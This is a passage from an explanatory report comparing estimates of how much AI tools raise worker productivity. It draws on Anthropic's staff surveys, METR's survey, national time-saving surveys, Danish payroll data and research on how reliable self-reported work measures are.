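| share of their work with Claude that nobody would have done otherwise | 27% on average | extra work among the new tasks |
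| share of work they could fully delegate to Claude | 0–20% for more than half of respondents | possible fully delegated share |

Suppose one employee matches all the averages, and her shares of work are shares of time. She spends 41% of her week without Claude and 59% with it. To get 50% more done overall, she has to be about 1.85 times as fast when she uses Claude (0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 = 1.5). That is plausible for someone who uses Claude for much of the day but reads and corrects its output, which is how Anthropic's engineers described their work. She can therefore use AI in most of her work and still be unable to hand over more than a fifth of it.

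Her 50% gain is less certain, because about 16% of her week (0.27 × 0.59) goes to work that nobody would have done without Claude, such as interactive dashboards and small repairs. If this extra work is worthless, she produces 21% more than before AI. If it is valued at the time she now spends on it, the gain is about 37%. The gain reaches 50% only if the extra work is valued at the time it would have taken by hand.

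The averages are also less precise than they look. Respondents chose from bands 20 points wide, such as 40–60%, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it turned these into averages. If it used the midpoints, the true average share could be ten points higher or lower even if everyone picked the right band. Fourteen percent of respondents chose the highest productivity band, "more than 100%", which had no upper limit. Counting each of them as 200% instead of 100% would raise the average gain by 14 points. The lowest delegation band includes people who could delegate nothing. Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean no checking, while others allowed for light oversight.

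Anthropic also asked about eleven kinds of coding task, and for almost all of them respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. But some spent much more time on tasks where they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or because it encouraged them to persist with problems they would once have abandoned. The questionnaire equated less time with being "more productive", which misclassifies someone who takes longer because she now tests her code more thoroughly.

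Anthropic's respondents recalled using AI in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% gain in productivity. That question covered Claude and other AI tools, while the question about the present covered only Claude, so AI use may have grown more than these figures suggest. Anthropic warns that memory may have distorted the answers. It also says the 50% gain roughly fits a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer after its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. This is weak support, because pull requests measure only the coding part of the job. If coding used to take half of people's time and its output rose by 67%, Kwa's basic formula gives a gain in total output of only 29%.

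### How the fourfold figure changed

Seven months later, Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. The fourfold figure first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic soon published more about the survey's method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and in June it described the survey again in its report on AI that builds AI.

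| | Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | technical staff | 130 employees from research teams |
| Statistic | geometric mean "on the order of 4×" | median of around 4 |
| Quantity | productivity uplift | output on the kinds of projects they would have had anyway |
| Comparison | no AI assistance | no access to any AI model |
| Anthropic's view | took it seriously and found it consistent with its own experience | thought the true uplift was "somewhat lower" but the claim plausible |

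The change of statistic probably makes little difference. If people are as likely to double the true figure as to halve it, the geometric mean and the median will be about the same.

Anthropic also changed how it described the quantity, which matters more. In April, it called the quantity an uplift on individual tasks. Someone can be four times as fast at each task she gives to Claude and gain far less over a week. The June wording refers to output on projects, which includes more of the week, and it seems to exclude projects that people took on only because of AI. Read literally, it describes something close to uplift on old tasks, which is a lower bound on value uplift in METR's framework. If the answers were accurate, the gain in value would be at least fourfold.

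But "the kinds of projects" is a loose restriction. A researcher may work on the same project as before but add charts and repeated analyses that she would never have done by hand. Anthropic also doubts that everyone kept to the definition. A footnote in its June report says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or subtleties in the question, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains.

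Respondents also had little experience with the model. Anthropic first gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview on February 24, so anyone who answered in March had used it for at most five weeks. That is enough time to notice that a task went quickly, but not to learn how much trouble the resulting code will cause. People who have just received a better model may also think mainly of the tasks it sped up and not yet notice which other tasks now slow them down.

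In Mythos Preview's first weeks, Anthropic employees made several claims that it had delivered a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up on each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people had underrated.

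The increase from earlier surveys is large, but part of it comes from the choice of average. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 16 employees estimated gains of between 30% and 700%. Their ordinary average was 152%, or a factor of about 2.5, but their median was 100%, or a factor of two. The median doubled between the two surveys, perhaps partly because the model was better and partly because the later survey asked 130 people instead of 16.

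### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Greenblatt's objection in Redwood Research's post starts from a strict definition, by which AI makes Anthropic four times as productive if the company would be just as happy with no AI and a technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Greenblatt calls this a fourfold serial labor acceleration. It is worth more than four times as many employees, because extra people have to coordinate and can't always work on the same problem at once.

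Greenblatt then estimates how much such a gain would speed up AI progress. If employees work L times as fast and have C times as much computing power for experiments, research progresses at a rate of about

L^0.55 × C^0.45.

With L = 4 and C = 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain. Overall progress would be 1.34 times as fast if the exponent on labor is 0.3, and 2.09 times as fast if it is 0.7. Greenblatt's own guess for L is 1.55, which would make overall progress 1.18 times as fast. That is close to the total speed-up of 15–20% that Amodei estimated in a podcast interview in February 2026, before staff had Mythos Preview.

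Anthropic and Greenblatt agree that a fourfold uplift would less than double the pace of progress, but they disagree about how much uplift a doubling would take. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3, and he believes that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give about 8. Anthropic wrote that it would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or around 40. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe if "uplift" means serial labor acceleration. He would find it reasonable if Anthropic meant that its staff, answering from a general impression, might say "40" by the time progress had doubled. In that case, an answer of "4" doesn't mean that staff do four hours of work in every hour either.

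Measuring the pace of AI progress hasn't settled how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. But it attributes the change to advances by human researchers, who told the company in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic admits that it can't show the public much evidence for this. It also argues that any help would have come from older models, since Mythos Preview's own effect will appear only in its successors. Greenblatt replies that if weaker models had sped up research a lot, people should expect a stronger one to speed it up even more.

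Greenblatt also has the impression that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is hard to verify but compatible with the poll, since respondents may have answered quickly and with a different quantity in mind. He complained that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent on it, and he later welcomed the details in the Opus 4.7 card. The June report still argues that many employees do their core work "multiple times faster" than they could without AI, which a factor of 1.55 would not support.

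### Asking whether AI could replace a colleague

Anthropic also asks staff whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and the wording of this survey may push answers down. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the version for Claude Opus 4.6, which had 16 respondents. They first read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling out a dangerous level of capability. The lowest answer they could give about the next three months was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so they had to give the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%.

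Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant. Four then chose the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR, which saw summaries of these exchanges, found no sign of strong pressure. But following up only on high answers will lower the average even if errors are equally common in both directions.

One of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level employee, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic didn't hold follow-up conversations this time but suspected they would have lowered these numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a longer version of the survey, in which respondents were almost evenly divided over week-long ambiguous tasks and more optimistic about well-defined ones. A model can help people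 do several times as much without being able to take over anyone's job, so these answers don't contradict the fourfold figure, but they do show that the same company's surveys can be biased in opposite directions.

### METR's survey of 349 workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code. METR found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200.

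Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample could be very different from the group as a whole. Suppose METR had emailed 1,000 people, of whom 100 were enthusiasts with an uplift of 3 and the other 900 had an uplift of 1.2. If 10% of the enthusiasts and 1.1% of the others replied, the response rate would be 2% and the sample would include about ten people from each group. The average uplift would be 2.1 in the sample but 1.38 among everyone emailed.

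METR asked people one question about speed and three about value. The value questions were how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for the value questions were between 1.4 and 2, compared with 3 for speed. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

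METR asked about the past and future with one of its value questions. Set beside Anthropic's figures, the answers are as follows (averages for Anthropic's first survey, medians for the rest):

| Survey | Period | Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | August 2024, recalled | amount done | 1.2 |
| METR, 2026 | March 2025, recalled | value | 1.3 |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | August 2025 | amount done | 1.5 |
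| METR, 2026 | early 2026 | value | 1.4–2 |
| METR, 2026 | early 2026 | speed | 3 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | March 2026 | output | 4 |
| METR, 2026 | March 2027, forecast | value | 2.5 |

Anthropic's fourfold figure is much closer to METR's figure for speed than to its figures for value, which suggests that Anthropic's staff may have been thinking mainly about speed. They also had access to a better model than METR's respondents generally did.

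METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. They may know from METR's earlier trials that people overestimate the benefits of AI, and have corrected their answers for this. Alternatively, they may have corrected too much, or do work in which AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Selection may also explain part of the difference, because METR's staff and their contacts were far more likely to take the survey than the strangers it emailed, so their answers depend less on who chose to reply.

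METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who gave a factor of at least ten on two or more value questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described work that METR thought current agents could not do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR calls these checks informal and open to its own bias. They are a reason to distrust extreme answers, but removing seven of the 349 respondents would hardly change a median.

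### Better questions

METR mainly advises AI companies to ask about value and define it carefully. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, because these groups are closer to the people who decide whether AI tools are worth their cost. Greenblatt would rather have an outside group interview employees who understand the different kinds of uplift in detail, even if they are not a representative sample. Both proposals could produce better-informed answers, though managers may be under pressure to justify their spending on AI.

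METR recommends that the replacement survey use neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option such as "less than 1%" or a field where people can enter any percentage. It also recommends that companies report how long respondents had used the model. METR would shorten its own survey because many participants complained of fatigue.

Surveys can also ask what people would give up to keep AI. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That seems broadly compatible with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. It had an AI model estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their whole salary. Employees also don't receive most of the value they produce, so they have little reason to pay for it. METR suggests asking employers instead, and removing some participants' access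 for a month so that the choice has consequences.

### What agreement between answers can prove

Inconsistent answers can show that someone has made a mistake. If a person says she would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work, she should also say that a month without AI would have given her about half the value. If she says 70%, which implies a factor of 1.43 rather than 2, at least one of her answers is wrong. METR intended these two questions to give matching results, but the results differed meaningfully. It also expected the question about copies to give clearly higher factors than the question about months, because the copies would have to coordinate, but the answers didn't obviously show this.

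METR describes the answers as broadly consistent because the value measures were moderately correlated and only 10 of the original 359 respondents gave answers bad enough to exclude. But the test was lenient. Answers about months and copies counted against a respondent only if they differed by at least a factor of three, and METR excluded people only when they had several problems. About two thirds of respondents had at least one possible problem, most often an impossible division of their working time. Stricter or looser exclusion rules would change the median for speed but leave most of the main results unchanged.

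Even perfectly consistent answers can share a bias that a consistency check would miss. Suppose three people have true uplifts of 1, 1.5 and 2, and each believes their uplift is twice its true value. They will answer 2, 3 and 4 to every version of the question. The answers to different versions will correlate perfectly with each other and with the true uplifts, but every answer will be double the true value. Respondents who notice that several questions measure the same thing can also adjust their answers to match.

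METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027 report that figure when the time comes. But this would still compare one belief with another. The factor of 1.3 that METR's respondents recalled for March 2025 is close to the gain of about 32% that developers perceived in a METR trial centered on that month. But METR also timed those developers and found that they overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

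## National surveys of workers and firms, checked against payroll records

Surveys of the general population give much smaller numbers than surveys of engineers. By their own estimates, US workers saved an average of 2.2% of their working hours with generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. The figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming based on a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The technical workers METR surveyed a few months earlier thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

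### From a user's saving to a national average

Bick and his co-authors ask people who used generative AI for work last week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. In November 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), users' answers came to 5.4% of their hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. People who had not used AI count as having saved nothing, which brings the average for all workers down to 1.4%. The general rule is

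workforce average = share of workers who used AI × (users' hours ÷ average hours) × saving as a share of users' hours.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers from mid-2025, found that 37.4% had used generative AI for work in the week before the survey, and that their working time fell by 3.8%. If users and non-users work the same number of hours, the average reduction for all workers is 0.374 × 3.8%, or 1.4%. Multiplying instead by the 51.8% who had used generative AI for work at some point would wrongly give 2.0%.

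The same multiplication for the United States, where 21.8% of workers use AI in a given week, gives 1.2% instead of the published 1.4%. One possible reason is that users work longer hours than other people. Another is that the 21.8% combines surveys from August and November, while the saving comes from November alone.

By the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing the national time saving of 2.17% by this share gives about 5.5% per user, barely above the 5.4% in November 2024. Most of the growth in the national figure therefore seems to come from new users rather than larger savings per user. Long-standing users may still be saving more than before, if new users save little and lower the average. The comparison is also rough because the St. Louis Fed revised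 its 2024 results after a change in question order.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) allows an independent check. In March 2026, 55% of workers said they used AI for at least one of 11 kinds of task, and 70% of those had used it in the last week. The Bureau asked this last group how many more hours they would have needed without AI:

| Answer | Share of last week's users | Assumed hours |
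|---|---|---|
| AI added time | 3% | −1 |
| no time saved | 10% | 0 |
| less than one hour | 25% | 0.5 |
| one to two hours | 31% | 1.5 |
| three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 |
| more than four hours | 15% | 6 |

The assumed hours in the last column imply that the average user saved about two hours. Since 38.5% of workers (0.55 × 0.70) had used AI that week, the average for all workers is about 0.76 hours, or 1.9% of a 40-hour week. Bick and his co-authors found 2.2% for the same quarter. The two estimates are close, especially since the Bureau's definition of AI also covers older technology such as voice recognition. But the top answer has no upper limit. If people who chose it saved an average of five hours, the workforce average is 1.8%, and if they saved ten, it is 2.5%.

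News reports can easily lose these distinctions. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported that 55% of workers use AI and that about a third of those save one to two hours on their "assignments". The Bureau's third refers only to people who had used AI in the last week, so the share of all workers is about 12%, not the roughly 17% that the article implies. A reader could also mistakenly think that the saving applies to each assignment.

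### Why technical staff report more

Having a technical job explains only a small part of the gap. According to the St. Louis Fed, people in computer and mathematical occupations saved 2.5% of their time in November 2024. Anthropic's staff recalled that AI had raised their output by 20% in August 2024. Both figures express the extra work as a share of hours worked, so they are directly comparable.

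A larger part comes from how much people use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours and saved 2.2%, so an hour with AI replaced about an hour and 20 minutes of work without it. If a typical worker gained that much from each hour with AI and used it in 59% of her work, as Anthropic's staff did in August 2025, she would get about 20% more done overall. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain, so they must also have gained more from each hour with AI or estimated their gains more generously. This split is approximate because work that "involves" Claude can include time when nobody is using it.

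Someone who designs AI systems may also choose better tasks for them, and has colleagues who can help. Bick and co-authors found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that, across the US economy, some people use generative AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work. A national average includes both enthusiasts and people in the same job who have barely tried AI, while Anthropic and METR mostly heard from enthusiasts.

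### Most of the saved hours go to a few workers

A US survey shows how uneven the savings are. For *AI and Time at Work*, a Northeastern University report, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. They found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least once a month, and 33% of all workers use it that often and save at least an hour a week. Only 9% save eight hours or more, but they account for more than half of all the hours saved. Similarly, about half of users in the Korean survey reported almost no change in their working time, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%.

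The Northeastern figures imply a higher average than Bick and his co-authors found. The lowest average that fits the answers is 0.96 hours, or 2.4% of a 40-hour week, which assumes that the 9% saved exactly eight hours and the other 24% exactly one. One likely reason for the difference is that the highest answer in the quarterly survey is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saved twelve hours gives the same answer as someone who saved five.

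But the Northeastern total depends heavily on the few workers who gave very high answers. If those who reported saving eight hours or more had saved only half that, the national total would fall by more than a quarter. The sample also came from online panels that people join by choice. Lazer and colleagues reweighted it to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with software than others of the same age and education.

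Workers with more education are more likely to save time with AI, mostly because more of them use it. AI saves at least an hour a week for 59% of workers with a graduate degree and 20% of those who stopped at high school. Among monthly users, the shares are much closer, at about 80% and 67%. Industries also differ widely, from 74% of workers in information and technology to 20% in hospitality and service. Users with formal training from their employer are more likely to save an hour (83% against 67%), but this doesn't prove that the training saves time, since employers probably train people whose jobs suit AI.

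### How the question changes the answer

Workers in other surveys have reported far larger time savings. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 organizations, who reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers an Hour a Day* (2025). The London School of Economics's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives that put the average at 7.5 hours a week. The job site Indeed surveyed more than 80,000 people in eight countries, and over 80% of workers who use AI said it saved them at least an hour a day, HR Dive reported.

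| Source | Quantity reported | Users' answer | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | change in weekly hours, task by task | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| St. Louis Fed | extra hours needed for last week's work | 2.2 hours | 5.4% |
| Allwork.Space, on OpenAI's survey | time saved per day | 40–60 minutes | 8–13% |
| LSE | time saved per week | 7.5 hours | 19% |

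The two lowest figures come from the surveys whose questions refer most closely to a real week of work. The Korean researchers asked first for total hours, then for hours actually worked excluding breaks, then for the person's main tasks, and only then how AI had changed the time each task took. Bick and his co-authors repeat back the hours that the person has just reported for last week. Someone asked how much time AI saves her "per day" may think of a good day. If she saves an hour on Tuesday and nothing on the other four days, she has saved 2.5% of a 40-hour week, but answering "an hour a day" would imply 12.5%. Differences between the samples must matter too, since OpenAI surveyed organizations that use its products.

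When a survey asks for a percentage, the answer can also be large even though the time saved is small. For example, a worker who uses AI for 6.3% of her hours and is 34% faster during those hours saves only about 2% of her week.

Answers about whether AI makes people "more productive" can't be converted into hours, because someone who saves ten minutes and someone who saves ten hours both answer yes. A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February 2026 found that 65% felt positive about AI's effect on productivity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 42% of respondents to a June 2025 Census survey reported a productivity boost. Answers about productivity also don't always match answers about time. About 73% of Northeastern's monthly users said that AI saved them at least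 an hour a week, but only 51% said that it was making people who do work like theirs more productive. Some may have been thinking of colleagues who use AI less, or may not count saved time as productivity.

Gallup's newer results (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*) suggest why even regular users often save only a small part of their week. Frequent users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. By Amdahl's law, searching much faster saves little total time for someone who spends most of the day in meetings.

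### What executives report

Surveys of firms give different estimates even of how many firms use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from late 2025 and found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. These two figures can differ because a count of firms gives a bakery with three employees as much weight as a bank with 30,000, and because workers may use a chatbot that their employer has never formally adopted.

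Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit the executives, most of whom were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. They reported that 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

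These answers are compatible with the workers' estimates. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, so saved time raises it only if people use that time to produce something the firm can sell. Even if a firm turned a 2% saving entirely into sales, an executive would struggle to separate it from price changes, new customers and a good or bad year, so "no effect" may often mean no effect large enough to notice.

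Workers can better judge how much time AI saves because they know how long a task used to take and how long it takes now. Executives see sales and staffing, so they can better judge whether the firm benefited. But most executives have limited personal experience of AI, which they use for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and workers have little reason to tell a manager that they now finish early. The St. Louis Fed points out that when employers don't know about the time saved, workers can use it for leisure on the job.

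Managers aren't always more cautious than workers, though. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reported in December that most ordinary workers disagreed with the bosses. Executives in the four countries also expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years than they saw in the last three. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas US employees expect it to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. A 1.4% gain over three years is still tiny compared with the gains engineers say they already have.

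### Danish workers' answers and their pay

Employers' records provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked workers' survey answers about AI chatbots to Danish government records of their monthly earnings, hours and occupations. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people to the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The second round covered 7,000 workplaces. All respondents worked in one of 11 occupations, including software development, teaching, law and office work, in which chatbots can save time on at least one task.

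The response rate was about 22%, so respondents may differ from people who didn't answer, but Humlum and Vestergaard could test for this better than most researchers can. They used the records to compare respondents with the whole population by earnings, wealth and experience. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part and found that people who needed more persuasion did not give different answers.

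Users chose a range for the time they saved on days they used a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard converted these ranges to 7.5 minutes (for up to 15), 37.5 minutes (for 15 to 60) and 90 minutes (for more than an hour), then adjusted for how often people used the tools. A daily user who saves 37.5 minutes each day saves 7.8% of an eight-hour day. For a weekly user, they count one day in five, so the saving falls to 1.6% of work time. This is too low for someone who uses a chatbot three days a week but reports weekly use.

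The average saving among users was 3.0% of hours, ranging from 6.1% in marketing and 5.6% in software development to 1.6% in accounting and 0.7% in teaching. Since only about 60% of respondents had ever used a chatbot for work, the average for all workers in these occupations was about 1.8%. About 16% of users saved more than an hour on days they used a chatbot, a much smaller share than in Indeed's survey.

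Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots had affected pay using difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in users' earnings with the change in non-users' earnings over the same period. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, but they already earned that much more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If one group's pay rises from 109 to 114.5 while the other's rises from 100 to 105, both have gained 5%, and the estimated effect is zero.

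That is close to what the records showed. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effects on earnings, hourly wages and hours were around zero, and the 95% confidence intervals for the average effect excluded anything larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effect in any single occupation, among daily users, or among people who reported saving more than an hour a day, though the estimates for smaller groups are less precise. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had a tighter limit of 1%. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, and the 2% limit depends on removing this trend correctly.

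The results for whole workplaces were similar. Where employers encouraged chatbots, total hours did not change relative to other workplaces, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. Jobs for people aged 22 to 25 declined in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but employers who encouraged chatbots did not cut these jobs more than other employers did. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that encouragement could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

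Chatbot users were, however, more likely to have moved to a new occupation. By December 2024, their work in their latest occupation exceeded the comparison group's by about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a large enough effect on pay could have shown up in the records.

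### How a real saving can leave pay unchanged

If a worker saves 3% of her time and her employer passes on the full value, her pay should rise by about 3%. The Danish intervals rule out an average rise that large, but not one of 1.5%, which would mean that employers pass on half of the gain. The 2025 version of the study estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay, according to Fortune (2025). A 3% saving would then raise pay by 0.1% to 0.2%, much too small to distinguish from zero in these records.

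Payroll hours can stay the same for the simpler reason that a full-time worker who finishes early usually stays until the end of the day or gets something else to do. Of the Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned extra breaks or leisure. The Korean researchers, by contrast, inferred partly from flat output that most of the saved time became leisure on the job. The Danish answers are self-reported, and people may not like to admit to idleness. Both findings can still be right if the other tasks add little output. Humlum raised this possibility in remarks that Futurism quoted, asking whether the task a worker moves to is productive.

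Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Between 8% and 18% of Danish users, depending on their employer's policy, had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Even some teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work, mainly because their students used chatbots. A teacher who saves half an hour on lesson plans but spends it looking for AI-written homework has saved no time overall.

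Employers may also keep the gain, or not know about it. Collective agreements can prevent individual raises, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect in occupations with flexible pay either. They suggest workers may accept the same pay in return for easier or more interesting work. New technology can also take years to pay off while firms reorganize and train people, as happened with computers.

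The Danish result therefore rules out a large average effect on users' pay or hours by the end of 2024, but not a rise in output, because the researchers had no data on firms' finances after 2022. An effect that reached users and non-users equally also wouldn't show up directly, because the comparison subtracts one group's change from the other's. Humlum and Vestergaard consider a large effect of this kind unlikely, because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. The data predate the coding agents behind engineers' largest claims.

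Other evidence is more favorable to AI but weaker on causation. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in US occupations whose work is highly exposed to language models. They compared occupations rather than users, so anything else that helped those occupations at the same time could distort the result. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, in both Europe and the United States, but no clear link with employment. They don't claim that AI caused the growth, and the growth might also have given firms the money to invest in AI.

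Another possible explanation is that Danish workers overestimated the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the full explanation, because 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings, which agrees with the records. But people can look up their earnings, whereas they have to estimate how much time a chatbot saved.

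## Known errors in what people report about their own work

Researchers were checking workers' accounts of their jobs against other evidence long before chatbots existed. Most of these checks concern simpler quantities than the time AI saves, such as hours worked last week, so claims about AI probably contain errors at least as large.

### Workers' descriptions of their jobs

Job analysis breaks a job down into tasks and skills, usually by asking workers how often they do each task, how important it is or how much time it takes. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 estimates of reliability from 46 studies. Reliability measures how well different people's ratings agree, or how well one person's ratings agree over time, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between people, it averaged 0.77 for specific tasks and 0.61 for broader activities. Workers' ratings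 were less reliable than those of professional analysts, and ratings of frequency were more reliable than ratings of time spent. An engineer's estimate that AI does 40% of her work is of the less reliable kind in all three respects, because it comes from a worker, covers something very broad and concerns time spent.

Asking more people helps. If one rating has a reliability of r, the average of k independent ratings has a reliability of

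kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula. With r at 0.3, the average of ten workers reaches 0.81. But reliability measures agreement, not accuracy, so asking more workers doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

People also like to look good. Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and colleagues tested how much this affects what workers say about their jobs in a field experiment, *Self-Presentation Processes in Job Analysis* (2004). Some questions named a task, and others named the ability to do it. Workers inflated the abilities more than the tasks, mainly by claiming abilities that their job didn't require. When people claim an ability, they are describing themselves, whereas a colleague could check whether they do a task. "How productive does AI make you?" is more like a question about ability, and "Which tasks did you use AI for yesterday?" is more like a question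 about tasks.

### Remembered hours and screen time

Surveys usually ask people how many hours they work in a week, while time diaries ask them to list everything they did in one day, with entries that must add up to 24 hours. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods in US data and found that people overestimated their working week by about 5–10%. In a 40-hour week, that is an error of two to four hours, similar in size to the 2.2 hours a week that American users said AI saved them in 2024.

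An error in total hours doesn't always distort an estimate of AI's effect. Someone who works 40 hours with AI and would need 44 without it might report 44 and 48.4. She would still be right that the work would take 10% longer without AI. That percentage would be wrong if she exaggerated only one of the two numbers.

People who reported working 75 hours or more a week overestimated by about 25 hours compared with their diaries. Jacobs argued in *Measuring Time at Work* (1998) that gaps like this are partly a statistical artifact. If people make random errors in both directions, many of those who give very high answers will have overestimated by chance, so their diaries will show fewer hours even if people are accurate on average.

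The same thing happens when someone collects the most impressive stories about AI. Suppose the average worker saves 10% of her time, true savings and random errors in reporting them both follow bell curves, and the errors vary as much as the savings do. Among people who report saving 30%, the average true saving is only 20%.

People seem to answer more accurately about a particular recent week than about a typical one. In *What Can Time-Use Data Tell Us about Hours of Work?* (2004), Frazis and Stewart found that Americans' answers about a specific week agreed well, on average, with diaries from the same weeks. This is a good sign for the quarterly survey by Bick and his co-authors, which asks about the previous week.

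Media researchers have made similar comparisons with phones and computers, which log their own use. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates and found an average correlation of only 0.38 between reported and logged use. The reports therefore account for about 14% of the variation in logged use between people (0.38 squared). People's estimates of how long they spend with a chatbot are probably unreliable too.

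### Errors in judging how much AI helps

An estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI resembles a prediction, and people often predict that work will go faster than it does. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was about 34 days, and the students took more than 55. This error would lead people to understate how much time AI saves them. Suppose a report takes three hours with AI and would take five without it, but its writer thinks it would have taken her only three and a half without it. She will say that AI saved her half an hour, when it saved two hours.

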